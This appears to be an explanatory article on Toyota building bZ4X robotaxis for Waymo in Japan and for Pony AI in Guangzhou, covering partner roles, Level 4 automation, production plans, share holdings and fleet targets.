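# Toyota's bZ4X robotaxi programs with Waymo and Pony AI

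## Who does what in a driverless taxi service

The Toyota bZ4X is a battery-electric crossover. Toyota also builds it as a robotaxi, a taxi that carries paying passengers with no human driver, for two unrelated companies. The two robotaxi versions use rival driving systems and are built under separate contracts. Pony AI, a Chinese developer of automated driving, opened a public service with the car in the southern Chinese city of Guangzhou on 16 November 2026. On 30 October, Toyota (2026) had announced that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, would start "initial operations" with its version in Japan in 2027.

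There are at least three possible explanations for Toyota working with both Waymo and Pony AI. Toyota may be choosing to supply many driving companies so that it sells cars whichever one succeeds. Law and politics may leave it little choice, if no single driving system can work both in China and in the countries where Waymo operates. Or Toyota may be becoming a replaceable supplier of car bodies, while the software companies keep the customers and most of the money. More than one of these could be true, and much depends on which jobs in the service Toyota holds.

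### The jobs

A robotaxi service involves seven jobs: building the car, supplying the system that drives it, installing that system in the car, owning the finished taxis, operating the fleet, providing the booking app, and permitting the service. The fleet operator charges, cleans, repairs and dispatches the taxis, and a government issues the permit. A single company could in principle do the other six jobs, but even the richest companies don't try. Automotive News reported that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent company Alphabet, told investors in April 2025 that "we can't possibly do it all ourselves".

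The base vehicle is the car as the carmaker designs it, before anyone adds the self-driving system. In both programs, that is the bZ4X, with its body, battery, motor, brakes and seats.

The driving system, which the industry also calls the driving stack, consists of sensors, computers and software. The sensors measure what is around the car. Software on the computers uses those measurements to estimate where other road users are and where they are likely to go next, then sends steering, braking and power commands to the base vehicle many times a second. Pony AI supplies one such system, now in its seventh generation, and Waymo supplies another, the Waymo Driver.

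Technicians used to convert finished cars into robotaxis by fitting them with sensors and computers away from the factory. Pony AI and Toyota built their earlier robotaxis on Lexus and Sienna models, according to Monika (2026), in *Pony.ai, Toyota launch public L4 service with Gen-7 bZ4X Robotaxi in Guangzhou*. For the bZ4X, they moved to factory integration, which means fitting the driving system where the car is built. Toyota plans the same for Waymo at its Takaoka plant in Toyota City, where the base vehicle will be assembled and Waymo's hardware fitted "under one roof". Factory integration gives the carmaker a job it did not have under conversion and makes it somewhat harder to replace, though how much harder is disputed.

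### One ride in Guangzhou

A passenger travelling from Nansha, a district in the south of Guangzhou, to the city centre can book through Pony AI's own app, PonyPilot, or through WeChat or Alipay. Савихина (2026) reported in *Pony.ai и Toyota запустили беспилотное такси в Гуанчжоу* that the service takes bookings around the clock. Pony AI is therefore responsible for bookings, and the passenger is its customer, even though the car carries Toyota's badge.

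The permit determines whether she can make this trip. Pony AI obtained a licence for "demonstration operation" in Guangzhou in April 2026. Its previously separate zones in Nansha and the city centre now form one area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026). The word "demonstration" can mislead, because the service may be open to the public. *小马智行与丰田量产Robotaxi广州接单 L4自动驾驶加速运营落地*, a news report (陈, 2026), also uses the word for the bZ4X launch while describing a public service, and Pony AI counts the model among those in fully driverless commercial operation.

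The passenger can set the air conditioning from the app before getting in, and the car unlocks over Bluetooth when her phone is near. During the trip, Pony AI's system sets the course and speed, and Toyota's steering and brakes carry out the commands.

After a passenger gets out, the taxi has to be made ready for the next one. Pony AI and Toyota share this work. According to Monika, Pony AI contributes its experience of running fleets in cities, and Toyota contributes its dealer network and maintenance skills. Toyota therefore remains involved in the Chinese service after the car leaves the factory.

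Ownership of the taxis is less clear. In February 2026 Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, Toyota's Mass-Produced Robotaxi Rollout Marks Dawn of Large-Scale Commercialization* reported that a joint venture of Pony AI and two Toyota companies would deploy the 1,000 cars planned for the year. This suggests that the joint venture would own the cars, but it could lease them instead. The owner bears the loss if a taxi stands idle or wears out early. Pony AI designed its current driving system to last ten years or 600,000 kilometres, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). A taxi that reached both limits together would average about 164 kilometres a day. Insurance is a similar cost, and the trend favours whoever pays it. Pony AI put the premium for one of its seventh-generation taxis at about 40% of that for a taxi with a human driver, down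 from about half in 2025.

Pony AI divides the jobs differently in other places. 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*, explained that under what Pony AI calls the co-built fleet model, partners buy the robotaxis and put them into service, and Pony AI collects a technology licence fee for as long as each car runs. In Europe, passengers book through the apps of Uber and of Verne, a Croatian company, so Pony AI has also given up its exclusive relationship with the customer there. The carmaker and the software company negotiate who does each job in the list, since none inherently belongs to either.

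For the bZ4X in Japan, Toyota will build the cars and install the hardware, Waymo will supply the driving system, and the taxis will carry passengers through Waymo's ride-hailing service. In Tokyo, crews from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu already operate Waymo's existing cars while Waymo adapts its technology to local roads, and the taxi-app company GO is also a partner, according to S&P Global's *Waymo details supervised autonomous robo-taxi trials in Tokyo*. Toyota and Waymo have not announced who will own the bZ4X fleet, whether Nihon Kotsu will look after it, or whether Toyota's dealers will get the repair work, so the bargaining over these roles is either unfinished or private. The initial operations in 2027 include testing and validation, so they are not the same as a paid public service.

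### What Level 4 means

Both programs aim at Level 4 on the engineering society SAE's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. A footnote to the Japanese text of Toyota's October announcement, *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), defines Level 4 as the system performing all of the driving under limited conditions. No human has to stand ready as backup. The limits can be a maximum speed, a kind of weather or a set of streets, such as Pony AI's zone in Guangzhou. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

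Many new private cars have driver assistance, which is Level 1 or 2. It may keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the person behind the wheel remains the driver and must watch the road throughout, even on a motorway, where the assistance can feel much like automated driving. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a human to take over when something goes wrong, so it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

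An onlooker can't tell a car's automation level from whether someone is in the driver's seat, because companies often test Level 4 systems with a trained person at the wheel, as Waymo does in Tokyo.

An ordinary car makes a poor robotaxi, however good the software, because it relies on a driver to take over when some parts fail. If the power steering fails, for example, the driver can still turn the wheel by hand. A Level 4 base vehicle therefore needs backup controls, with duplicate steering, braking, power supply and communication, so that one failure does not leave the car without control. The carmaker has to design most of this into the vehicle from the start, since it involves the brakes and the wiring. In the Guangzhou car, the backup controls are part of Toyota's platform, which Toyota and Pony AI validated together.

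### The companies

Toyota Motor Corporation, a Japanese carmaker, has robotaxi programs with both Waymo and Pony AI. It does not supply the driving system in either program.

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google. Openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the number of cities where it gives the public fully autonomous rides to 14, and its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. It does not depend on Toyota for vehicles. In May 2026 it announced public rides in the Ojai, a four-seat minivan it builds with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides*, 2026). It has also turned to Jaguar and Hyundai for vehicles.

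Pony AI develops driving systems for taxis and trucks, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. At the end of September 2026 it had 2,768 robotaxis and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year. Its revenue for the quarter was $44.6 million and its operating loss was $68.7 million, so it is still a small company compared with Toyota. In August it passed 100 million kilometres of autonomous driving (Ma, 2026, *Pony.ai's autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization*). That total is not directly comparable with Waymo's, which includes only driving without a human at the wheel.

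GAC Toyota, a joint venture between Toyota and Guangzhou Automobile Group (GAC), builds the Pony AI version of the bZ4X on the fifth production line of its Guangzhou plant. *Toyota, Pony.ai Begin Mass Producing Robotaxis* (2026) reports a plan to build more than 1,000 of the cars that year. GAC also supplies Pony AI with its own robotaxi, the Aion V, and the state-owned Beijing carmaker BAIC supplies a third model.

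Woven by Toyota, Toyota's software subsidiary, works on automated driving and vehicle software. It is also involved in Woven City, a real-world test course for mobility in Shizuoka Prefecture, and in September 2026 it signed an agreement with the prefecture to develop and test new services there (Woven by Toyota, 2026). In *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward*, the company says its strength lies between advanced technology and the demands of mass production. Its announced role with Waymo is modest so far. Woven by Toyota, Toyota and Waymo will explore how Waymo's data and experience could make roads safer for other people. Separately, Toyota and Waymo are looking at automated driving for personally owned vehicles.

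### One car, three names

Reports on the two programs use three names for the same base vehicle. Toyota sells it as the bZ4X in Japan, where it added a roomier variant, the bZ4X Touring, in February 2026. In the United States it is called the bZ, so *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ* (Pappas, 2026) uses that name, although the taxi will start service in Japan. In China it is called the 铂智4X, or Bozhi 4X in Latin letters, and Jiemian's *Pony.ai rolls out first mass-produced Bozhi 4X robotaxi with Toyota partners* uses that form.

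### Timeline

- 2019: Toyota and Pony AI begin to work together on automated driving.
- August 2023: Pony AI, Toyota's Chinese subsidiary and GAC Toyota announce a joint venture, with an investment of 1 billion yuan, to develop and produce a robotaxi.
- April 2025: Pony AI shows the bZ4X robotaxi in Shanghai beside its BAIC and GAC models, with production of all three due later that year.
- 29 April 2025: Toyota and Waymo (2025) announce a preliminary agreement.
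- 9 February 2026: Pony AI (2026), in *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis*, announces the first production car from the Guangzhou line, after the 2025 date has slipped.
- April 2026: Pony AI obtains its demonstration licence in Guangzhou.
- 30 October 2026: Toyota and Waymo announce that Toyota will build the bZ4X for Waymo at Takaoka, with initial operations in Japan in 2027.
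- 16 November 2026: Pony AI and Toyota open the bZ4X service in Guangzhou to the public.

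## The agreement with Waymo to build taxis in Japan

Waymo has two projects in Japan, with different partners. Toyota is to build it a car, while the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the booking app GO are to help it run a taxi service in Tokyo. Both projects reach an important stage in 2027. It would make sense to use the car in the service, but the companies have not announced plans to do so. Some news reports have treated the two projects as one, but Toyota has no announced role in the Tokyo service.

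### From a preliminary agreement to the bZ4X

Toyota (2025) announced its preliminary agreement with Waymo on 30 April 2025 in Tokyo (29 April in California). The agreement committed the companies only to "explore a collaboration". They wanted to develop "a new autonomous vehicle platform" together and study how Waymo's technology could improve personally owned vehicles. Woven by Toyota was to join as a "strategic enabler".

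The companies did not disclose the terms and were still working out what products might follow, according to Transport Topics' *Toyota Starts Collaboration on Autonomous Cars With Waymo*. The clearest sign that the agreement would lead to taxis was a remark by Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, who looked forward to "incorporating their vehicles into our ride-hailing fleet". The rest of Toyota's announcement focused more on private cars than on taxis. Eighteen months later, the taxi had a named model, a factory and a starting year, while Toyota and Waymo were still only exploring what to do about private cars.

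On 27 March 2026, Waymo held a briefing in Tokyo for journalists who cover car technology. Its chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, said that Waymo planned to work with Toyota in Japan and that the two were "exploring together what we can do to develop self-driving cars". *Will Tokyo Be Waymo's First Toyota Market?*, an article in the industry newsletter The Autonomy Economy, reported the quotation and concluded that the companies were now "actively co-developing" a new vehicle platform. That conclusion seems to go further than Panigrahi's remarks. Waymo's own account of the briefing (Waymo, 2026) describes its work with Nihon Kotsu and GO but does not mention Toyota.

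On 30 October 2026, Toyota and Waymo named the car as the bZ4X, an existing model. Pony AI had already shown a robotaxi version of it in the same month as the preliminary agreement. Toyota and Waymo said their plan built on the 2025 agreement, but they did not mention a new platform or explain why they chose this car. They may have dropped the idea of a new platform, postponed it, or always meant something like an adapted bZ4X.

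### The production plan at Takaoka

Installing Waymo's hardware at the Takaoka factory will give the company a second source of finished robotaxis. Waymo already fits its hardware to other carmakers' vehicles at a site near Phoenix, Arizona, and is expanding that site towards a capacity of tens of thousands of cars a year, according to industry analyst 今泉 (2026) in *【産業調査】トヨタ×Waymo、自動運転bZ4Xを高岡工場で量産へ*. Takaoka could let Waymo add cars without enlarging a site of its own.

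Installing a driving system on a car production line involves more than bolting on sensors. 今泉 set out four engineering problems that any carmaker would have to solve:

- **Sensor position:** The software has to know exactly where each camera, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) sits on the car. The factory must keep small differences between cars under control, and someone has to check the positions again as parts age or after a repair.
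- **Failures:** The carmaker has to show that the whole vehicle can reach a safe state after a fault, whether in the driving computer or in the parts that the backup controls duplicate.
- **Commands:** The driving system's instructions must reach Toyota's steering, brakes and motor reliably. The two sides also need a way to detect faults in each other's equipment and a rule for which system has control.
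- **Final inspection:** Workers have to test the sensors, the computers and their links to the car before it leaves the plant, which an ordinary car inspection does not cover.

Toyota has not published the process or the inspection equipment it will use, so these are general requirements, not a description of Takaoka. They suggest that Toyota is taking on more than it would if it shipped ordinary bZ4Xs to Phoenix. Workers at Takaoka would need to know in detail how Waymo's equipment fits the car, and Waymo would need to trust Toyota's checks.

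In its English announcement, Toyota called the cars "high-volume, domestically manufactured vehicles". "High-volume" probably describes the bZ4X as a model rather than the size of the robotaxi fleet, because the Japanese text uses the ordinary term for a mass-produced car, 量産車, and neither version includes a production figure for the Waymo cars.

After Japan, Toyota and Waymo plan to introduce the car in the United Kingdom and then in other markets where Waymo runs services, over "the following years". They have set no dates for these launches. Jiji Press (2026), in *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan*, pointed out that right-hand-drive cars are the norm in Britain, as in Japan. Toyota could therefore send much the same car to both countries if Waymo gets the permits. Toyota did not name the United States, Waymo's largest market, although "other markets" could include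 it.

### The taxi service with Nihon Kotsu and GO

Waymo's work in Tokyo began before its agreement with Toyota. In December 2024, Waymo announced in *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024) that it would bring cars to the city with the two companies. The aim at that point was to learn, as the Waymo Driver had to adapt to driving on the left and to one of the most densely populated cities in the world.

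Nihon Kotsu set up a depot for the cars and sent crew members to Phoenix for training. In April 2025, Nihon Kotsu's drivers were about to start driving Waymo's cars manually in seven central Tokyo wards: Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chūō, Shinagawa and Kōtō (Waymo, 2025). The drives let Waymo record data for detailed three-dimensional maps and study how professional drivers handle Tokyo's streets. Waymo's engineers then planned to use the maps to build a simulation of the city centre, in which they could adapt the software to local traffic without putting anyone at risk.

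By March 2026, the Waymo Driver had started driving the cars itself, with Nihon Kotsu crew members behind the wheel. Drivers were still on board in mid-September, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. By then, Waymo had been in Tokyo for almost a year and a half.

On 15 September 2026, Tokyo time, the three companies announced that they had agreed to prepare for the commercial launch of a driverless service in 2027 (Waymo, *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*). The service would run day and night, and passengers could book through the GO or Waymo app. It would start with a small fleet (Waymo gave no number) and grow gradually to around 100 cars in "key Tokyo neighborhoods". GO's president, Hiroshi Nakajima, described it as "a full commercial service".

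Waymo made the date conditional on national and local authorities approving the service and on the companies finishing validation of Waymo's technology and their joint operations. The date has arguably been delayed once already. According to The Autonomy Economy, Panigrahi suggested at the March briefing that a Tokyo launch could be ready in a few months, which the newsletter took to mean July or August 2026.

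青山 (2026) reported in *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* that the September agreement divides the work in some detail. The table compares these jobs with those in the bZ4X agreement.

| Company | bZ4X agreement, October 2026 | Tokyo service, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Builds the car and installs Waymo's hardware | No announced job |
| Waymo | Supplies the driving system and the ride-hailing service | Supplies the driving technology, supporting infrastructure, vehicle management system and one of the two apps |
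| Nihon Kotsu | No announced job | Handles daily operations, the depots and local support for passengers |
| GO | No announced job | Deals with taxi operators, designs the service and supplies the other app |

Waymo's two Tokyo partners, GO and Nihon Kotsu, are closely linked. Ichiro Kawanabe is chairman of GO and a director of Nihon Kotsu, and in 2025 he also chaired the Japan Taxi Association. Between them, the two companies already look after the cars and, with Waymo, deal with passengers. Toyota has a role in maintenance in Guangzhou, but in Tokyo Nihon Kotsu already runs the depots. If the bZ4X joins the Tokyo fleet, Toyota might get little more than the sale of the car and some specialised repairs. This is only weak evidence that Toyota is becoming a supplier of car bodies, because the companies could still give Toyota's dealers a role.

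### Whether the Tokyo taxis will be bZ4Xs

Waymo did not name a car model or mention Toyota in its September post. 今泉 reviewed the October announcements by Toyota, Waymo and Woven by Toyota and found no official statement that all 100 cars in the fleet would be bZ4Xs. He also listed the Japanese cities for the car as undisclosed.

News reports differ on where the taxis would operate. Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, wrote that the companies aimed to have a bZ4X robotaxi fleet on Tokyo's streets by 2027. News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* reported on the same day that they had not yet chosen a location and would consider service areas in the coming months. Toyota's announcement mentions only "Japan", which fits the second report better.

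One hint in the other direction is that Toyota, in English, described the partnership as a milestone in "the expansion of Japan's first fully autonomous ride-hailing service". Expansion implies a service that already exists or is at least planned, and the obvious candidate is the one in Tokyo. But in the Japanese version, Toyota didn't mention expansion and called the plan a major step towards creating Japan's first fully autonomous taxi service to use mass-produced cars built in the country. On that reading, the Tokyo service could open first with imported cars, and a later service with Japanese-built cars would still be a "first".

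Waymo will probably add bZ4Xs to its Tokyo fleet at some point, but not as its first cars. It has been testing Jaguar I-PACEs in Tokyo. In April 2026, before anyone had named the bZ4X, the newsletter The Autonomy Economy guessed that the Jaguars would carry the first paying passengers and that Toyotas would gradually replace them. That order seems the most practical, because the bZ4X will only begin its tests in Japan in 2027, the same year Waymo wants to open to the public. Waiting for the bZ4X would add a second set of tests before a launch that already depends on official approval.

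### "Launch" or "test"

Jiji Press reported that Toyota "will launch the first driverless taxis in Japan in 2027", and News On Japan used similar words in its headline. In *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, Moon (2026) interpreted the same announcement as the start of testing. Only the first two reports would lead a reader to expect rides in 2027.

Toyota's text supports Moon better, but its English and Japanese versions differ slightly. In English, Toyota and Waymo will begin "initial operations to test and validate" a bZ4X fleet, so testing is the purpose of the operations. The Japanese phrase, 試験・検証を含む初期運行, means initial operations that include testing and validation. Those operations could therefore include more than testing, possibly passenger rides, though Toyota did not promise any.

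The headings go further than the text below them. According to the English heading, the companies will "begin scaling" the fleet in 2027, and according to the Japanese one, the bZ4X for Waymo's autonomous taxis will start running in Japan that year. A reader could reasonably take either to mean a launch. However, according to 今泉, Woven by Toyota published a document on the same day that distinguishes the initial operations of 2027 from the commercial operations to follow. Because this document comes from inside the Toyota group, it is fairly strong evidence for the narrower reading.

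The reports of a "launch" are also misleading about who would run the taxi service. In every version of the plan, passengers would ride with Waymo, and Toyota would supply the cars, as Jaguar did for Waymo's service in San Francisco.

Waymo had made its Tokyo service conditional on official approval, but Toyota did not set that condition for the initial operations. Waymo already tests in Tokyo with a driver on board, so the bZ4X could probably begin the same way, and the companies could then keep their promise for 2027 without carrying passengers.

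### What the companies have not disclosed

Much of what an outsider would need in order to judge the deal is still private:

- **Number of cars:** Toyota and Waymo have not announced how many bZ4Xs they will put on the road in Japan. The figure of 100 belongs to the Tokyo service. Even if every one of those cars were a bZ4X, the fleet would be about a tenth of the 1,000 or more that Pony AI and Toyota planned to build in China in 2026.
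- **Price:** They have not disclosed what Waymo will pay for a car, or whether Toyota will charge separately for fitting the hardware. A high price for installation would suggest that Toyota has bargaining power.
- **Ownership:** Waymo, Toyota, a taxi company or a finance company could own the cars.
- **Exclusivity:** Toyota evidently remains free to build for Pony AI in China, and Waymo buys cars from other manufacturers. But either company could have made a narrower promise, for example that Waymo will use only Toyotas in Japan. The Autonomy Economy expected Tokyo to become "solely" a Toyota market in time, without citing any agreement to that effect.
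- **Cities:** Tokyo is the natural place to start, since Waymo has its maps, depot and trained crews there. Toyota has not confirmed it, or named any British city.
- **Date of paid service:** The only public date for paid driverless rides with Waymo in Japan is the 2027 target for the Tokyo service, and it does not apply to any particular car.

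## The program with Pony AI in China

Toyota has closer ties to Pony AI than to Waymo. It builds the cars and has invested about $400 million in Pony AI, and two Toyota companies share a joint venture with Pony AI. Toyota could therefore earn money from the Chinese service in several ways, although it may no longer own a stake in Pony AI.

### From test cars to a joint venture

Toyota and Pony AI announced in August 2019 that they would develop self-driving cars together in China, according to Li. Toyota invested in Pony AI in 2020. Dai reported in the South China Morning Post that Toyota put in $400 million of a $462 million funding round, which valued Pony AI at just over $3 billion. On those figures, Toyota supplied 87% of the new money and received roughly 13% of the company.

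EqualOcean reported that by August 2023 about 200 of the partners' converted Lexus and Sienna robotaxis were running on Pony AI's platform in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. That was enough to test a driving system and learn how to run a service, but to expand much further, the partners needed a car that could be mass-produced.

On 4 August 2023, Pony AI signed an agreement with Toyota's Chinese subsidiary and GAC Toyota to form a joint venture. Pony AI's announcement, *Pony.ai and Toyota to Form Joint Venture to Advance Mass Production*, put the planned investment at more than 1 billion yuan, or about $139 million. GAC Toyota would supply Toyota-branded electric cars with backup controls, and Pony AI would add its driving system. The cars would carry passengers through PonyPilot+, Pony AI's robotaxi network. The first car left the factory two and a half years after the agreement.

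The partners planned to set up the joint venture in 2023 but missed that date. MarkLines' *JV among GAC Toyota, Toyota China, and Pony.ai established* reports that it was established on 1 May. The year must be 2024 or later, because the partners did not sign until August 2023. The company, Zhuifeng Intelligent Technology (Guangzhou), has registered capital of 798 million yuan, which is the amount its owners have undertaken to pay in. This is about a fifth less than the planned investment, and the venture could borrow the difference or raise it later.

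It is unclear how the three partners divide the venture's shares. GAC owns part of GAC Toyota, so even a large combined holding for the two Toyota companies would not belong entirely to Toyota. The split would also affect who decides what the venture does after its first 1,000 cars, including whether it keeps buying Pony AI's driving system. Pony AI's *Annual Report 2025* reports no material purchase or sale of a joint-venture stake in 2025, so the company's share probably did not change much that year.

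### Toyota's stake in Pony AI

Pony AI's shares have traded in New York since November 2024. Toyota's holding appeared soon afterwards in the quarterly reports that large investors must file with the American regulator about their US-traded shares. 13foresight's *TOYOTA MOTOR CORP/ PONY PONY AI INC*, a web page that tracks these reports, lists Pony AI among Toyota's holdings until the third quarter of 2025.

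Quiver Quantitative's *Pony.ai Reports 160% Year Over Year Revenue Growth in Robotaxi Services* records that Toyota "removed" its entire reported position in Pony AI, 42,453,831 shares, in the fourth quarter for an estimated $615.6 million.

The dollar figure is weaker evidence of a sale than it seems. It equals the number of shares multiplied by $14.50, the price at which Pony AI's American shares finished 2025, according to 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's results. The tracker had no record of a buyer or a payment, and evidently calculated what the shares were worth at the end of the year.

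Toyota may have sold its shares, or it may have exchanged its American certificates for ordinary shares in Hong Kong, where Pony AI also listed in that quarter. The American report covers only securities that trade in the United States, so an exchange would remove the holding from it even if Toyota had kept every share. Toyota's present stake is unconfirmed and could be anything from nothing to about a tenth of the company.

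The upper figure comes from the share count in the annual report. Pony AI had about 434 million shares in the spring of 2026, so 42.5 million shares would be 9.8%. Even this stake, the largest plausible one, would not let Toyota direct Pony AI. It would carry less than 4% of the votes, because the two founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each. James Peng, the chief executive, has 51.6% of the votes on most matters, and Tiancheng Lou, the chief technology officer, has another 18.1%.

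What Toyota has gained from the partnership so far depends a great deal on whether it sold its shares. Pony AI's American shares closed at $3.70 on 18 November 2026, about three-quarters below their price at the end of 2025. At that price, 42.5 million shares are worth around $157 million, well under half of what Toyota invested in 2020. Selling them in late 2025 would have raised several times as much.

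Pony AI also depends less on Toyota's money than it once did. It raised more than $800 million from its Hong Kong listing, and it held $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September 2026, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*. It used about $78 million in the quarter. At that rate, the money would last more than three years without another investment as large as Toyota's in 2020.

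### Who owns the cars and who collects the fares

The joint venture probably owns the bZ4X taxis. Gasgoo reported that the venture would deploy them, which matches the plan at its founding. According to MarkLines, the first phase of that plan was to put 1,000 driverless bZ4Xs into service.

Pony AI's annual report fits this reading. It lists the Toyota cars under joint deployment, Pony AI's English name for its co-built fleet model. According to the report, the partners share the income from running the vehicles. The venture also has enough capital for 1,000 cars. Pony AI expects its 2027 robotaxi for China to cost less than 230,000 yuan complete, so 1,000 cars at about that price would use less than a third of the 798 million yuan. The bZ4X may well cost more, but the venture could afford 1,000 of them even at three times that price.

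However, Pony AI wrote in its annual report that "we have secured 1,000 bZ4X vehicles this year", which could mean that it had bought them or only that the venture had promised them to its service. The second meaning seems more likely, since Pony AI used the phrase while explaining joint deployment. Pony AI's fleet total doesn't show whether it bought the vehicles either, because the total includes cars that its partners have paid for.

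On the day of the launch, 东方财富网's *丰田与小马智行合作车型铂智4X Robotaxi在广州开启示范运营* (2026) carried a statement from Toyota's Chinese subsidiary naming Pony AI as the provider of the ride service. Pony AI therefore presumably collects the fare and passes some of it to whoever funded the car. The companies have not announced how they divide it.

Pony AI's robotaxi revenue was $17.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, including both passengers' fares and income from delivering cars to partners. 凤凰网 pointed out that the company does not say how much came from each. Fares rose by almost 400% from a year earlier, but deliveries to partners in China and abroad grew too. If the Toyota venture, which Pony AI partly owns, bought driving systems for its bZ4Xs during the quarter, the payment could be included in this revenue and mistaken for fares.

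The quarter also ended on 30 September, more than six weeks before the bZ4X launch. The fourth-quarter results will be the first to include the public service, and they will cover only half a quarter of it.

### From the factory to the street

Toyota was still a minor supplier to Pony AI in 2025. Pony AI's annual report states that no shareholder with more than 5% of the company had an interest in any of its five largest suppliers or customers that year. Toyota held more than 5% for at least most of 2025, so neither GAC Toyota nor the joint venture should have been among them. Based on Pony AI's published percentages, any supplier outside the top five accounted for less than 5% of its purchases.

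Production began the following February. Gasgoo reported that GAC Toyota and Pony AI had developed a production line specifically for the robotaxi, with its own systems for managing production, quality and safety. Pony AI described production as a joint effort in *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis*. The bZ4X came later than the other two models in Pony AI's current range, which had entered commercial service in November 2025.

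On 24 April 2026, Pony AI announced in *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026) that the bZ4X had received a permit for road tests in Guangzhou. The company was already running driverless taxis in the city, but a new car model still had to go through testing. The permit covered only tests of the bZ4X and was separate from Pony AI's "demonstration operation" licence of the same month.

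Sources disagree about when the car first carried passengers. Pony AI's August post *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services* said the Toyota model had "entered service in China's tier-one cities", meaning Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Pulse 2.0's *Pony AI* also reported that all three models were in "daily service". But in November, Toyota and Pony AI presented the Guangzhou launch as the start of the service.

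The August cars may have carried passengers in a trial, or with a safety operator on board, before the companies formally opened the service. Toyota's Chinese subsidiary described the November start as 正式, "officially", which is consistent with a less formal service beforehand. Pony AI may also have overstated its plans. November is the safer date for public driverless rides, because Toyota confirmed it and named a place.

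Going by that date, the car reached the public just over nine months after the first production model. This gives a rough idea of what to expect in Japan, where Toyota and Waymo have yet to start testing their version. If their first car left Takaoka at the start of 2027 and progress were equally fast, passengers could ride in it by the autumn, though the Japanese authorities could be slower or quicker than Guangzhou's.

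### The service in Nansha

The service started on 16 November in Nansha, the district where, according to Monika, GAC Toyota is located. The first taxis are therefore working close to the factory that built them, which should make early faults easier to deal with. Toyota's Chinese subsidiary named only Nansha as the starting point for the bZ4X, although Pony AI's wider service also covers the city centre.

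Besides PonyPilot, WeChat and Alipay, passengers can book through "several other platforms", according to Toyota's subsidiary. It did not name them, but Pony AI's robotaxis in general are also available through Amap, a Chinese map app. Neither company mentioned booking through a Toyota app.

Toyota's dealers are part of a support system for maintenance, charging and cleaning, according to 陈. A robotaxi needs all of these more often than a private car, because it may run day and night and has no driver to notice a smell or a worn tyre. Dealers already have workshops, spare parts and mechanics who know the bZ4X, so Pony AI does not have to build its own repair network in each city.

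It is less clear how the dealers share this work with Pony AI. Schock (2026) wrote in *Pony.ai und Toyota starten bZ4X-Robotaxi in Guangzhou*, an article written with AI assistance, that Toyota's service network handles maintenance, charging and upkeep. The companies' own wording could also mean that Pony AI's depots clean and charge the cars, and the dealers only repair them.

The dealers were part of the original plan. EqualOcean reported in 2023 that the venture would use the service operations of GAC Toyota's dealers. But according to Pony AI's annual report, the company's other carmaking partners have a similar role in repairs and charging. Toyota's network may be better than theirs.

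### The target of 1,000 cars

Toyota and Pony AI have cited the figure of 1,000 cars since early in their venture, but their stated plans for the cars have changed. On 9 February 2026 Pony AI announced a plan to "produce more than 1,000" that year and gradually introduce them into service. Jiemian reported this as a plan to "deploy about 1,000" in 2026. By April Pony AI itself was saying it would "deploy" 1,000 cars across China's tier-one cities that year.

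The difference matters because the bZ4X spent most of the year in testing. GAC Toyota could meet the February target by building 1,000 cars by 31 December, even if hundreds of them were still parked. To meet the April target, Pony AI would have to put the cars into service, and the public service opened with only 45 days left in the year.

No public figure shows how many bZ4Xs GAC Toyota has built or how many are carrying passengers. Pony AI's third-quarter results give a total for all its robotaxis but no breakdown by model, and Schock noted at the launch that the size of the Guangzhou fleet was undisclosed. The totals set some limits on how many bZ4Xs there could be.

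| Date | All Pony AI robotaxis | bZ4Xs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 270 | None |
| 25 March 2026 | 1,446 | No count |
| 30 June 2026 | 1,975 | No count |
| 30 September 2026 | 2,768 | No count |
| Target for 31 December 2026 | 3,500 | About 1,000 |

According to a note in the annual report, the 1,446 robotaxis counted in March 2026 were cars that "had been produced". Some may have been waiting for permits or for assignment to a city. If Pony AI still counts this way, the total of 2,768 at the end of September is also the number of cars built, and the number on the road could be much smaller.

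The total grew by 1,322 cars between 25 March and 30 September, spread across three models. The bZ4X would have had to make up three-quarters of that growth to supply 1,000 cars, which seems too large a share for a model that was still in testing for much of that time. For illustration, an equal split would have meant around 440 new bZ4Xs by the end of September, but GAC Toyota may have built cars faster or slower than the other factories.

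Pony AI needs 732 more robotaxis in the fourth quarter to reach its year-end target of 3,500, as 凤凰网 calculated. It added 793 in the third, so the target looks within reach. If it ends the year with exactly 3,500 and retires no old cars, the fleet must have included at least 268 bZ4Xs by the end of September for the model to reach 1,000, even if all 732 additions are bZ4Xs. That minimum would be higher if the other two factories also delivered cars in the fourth quarter.

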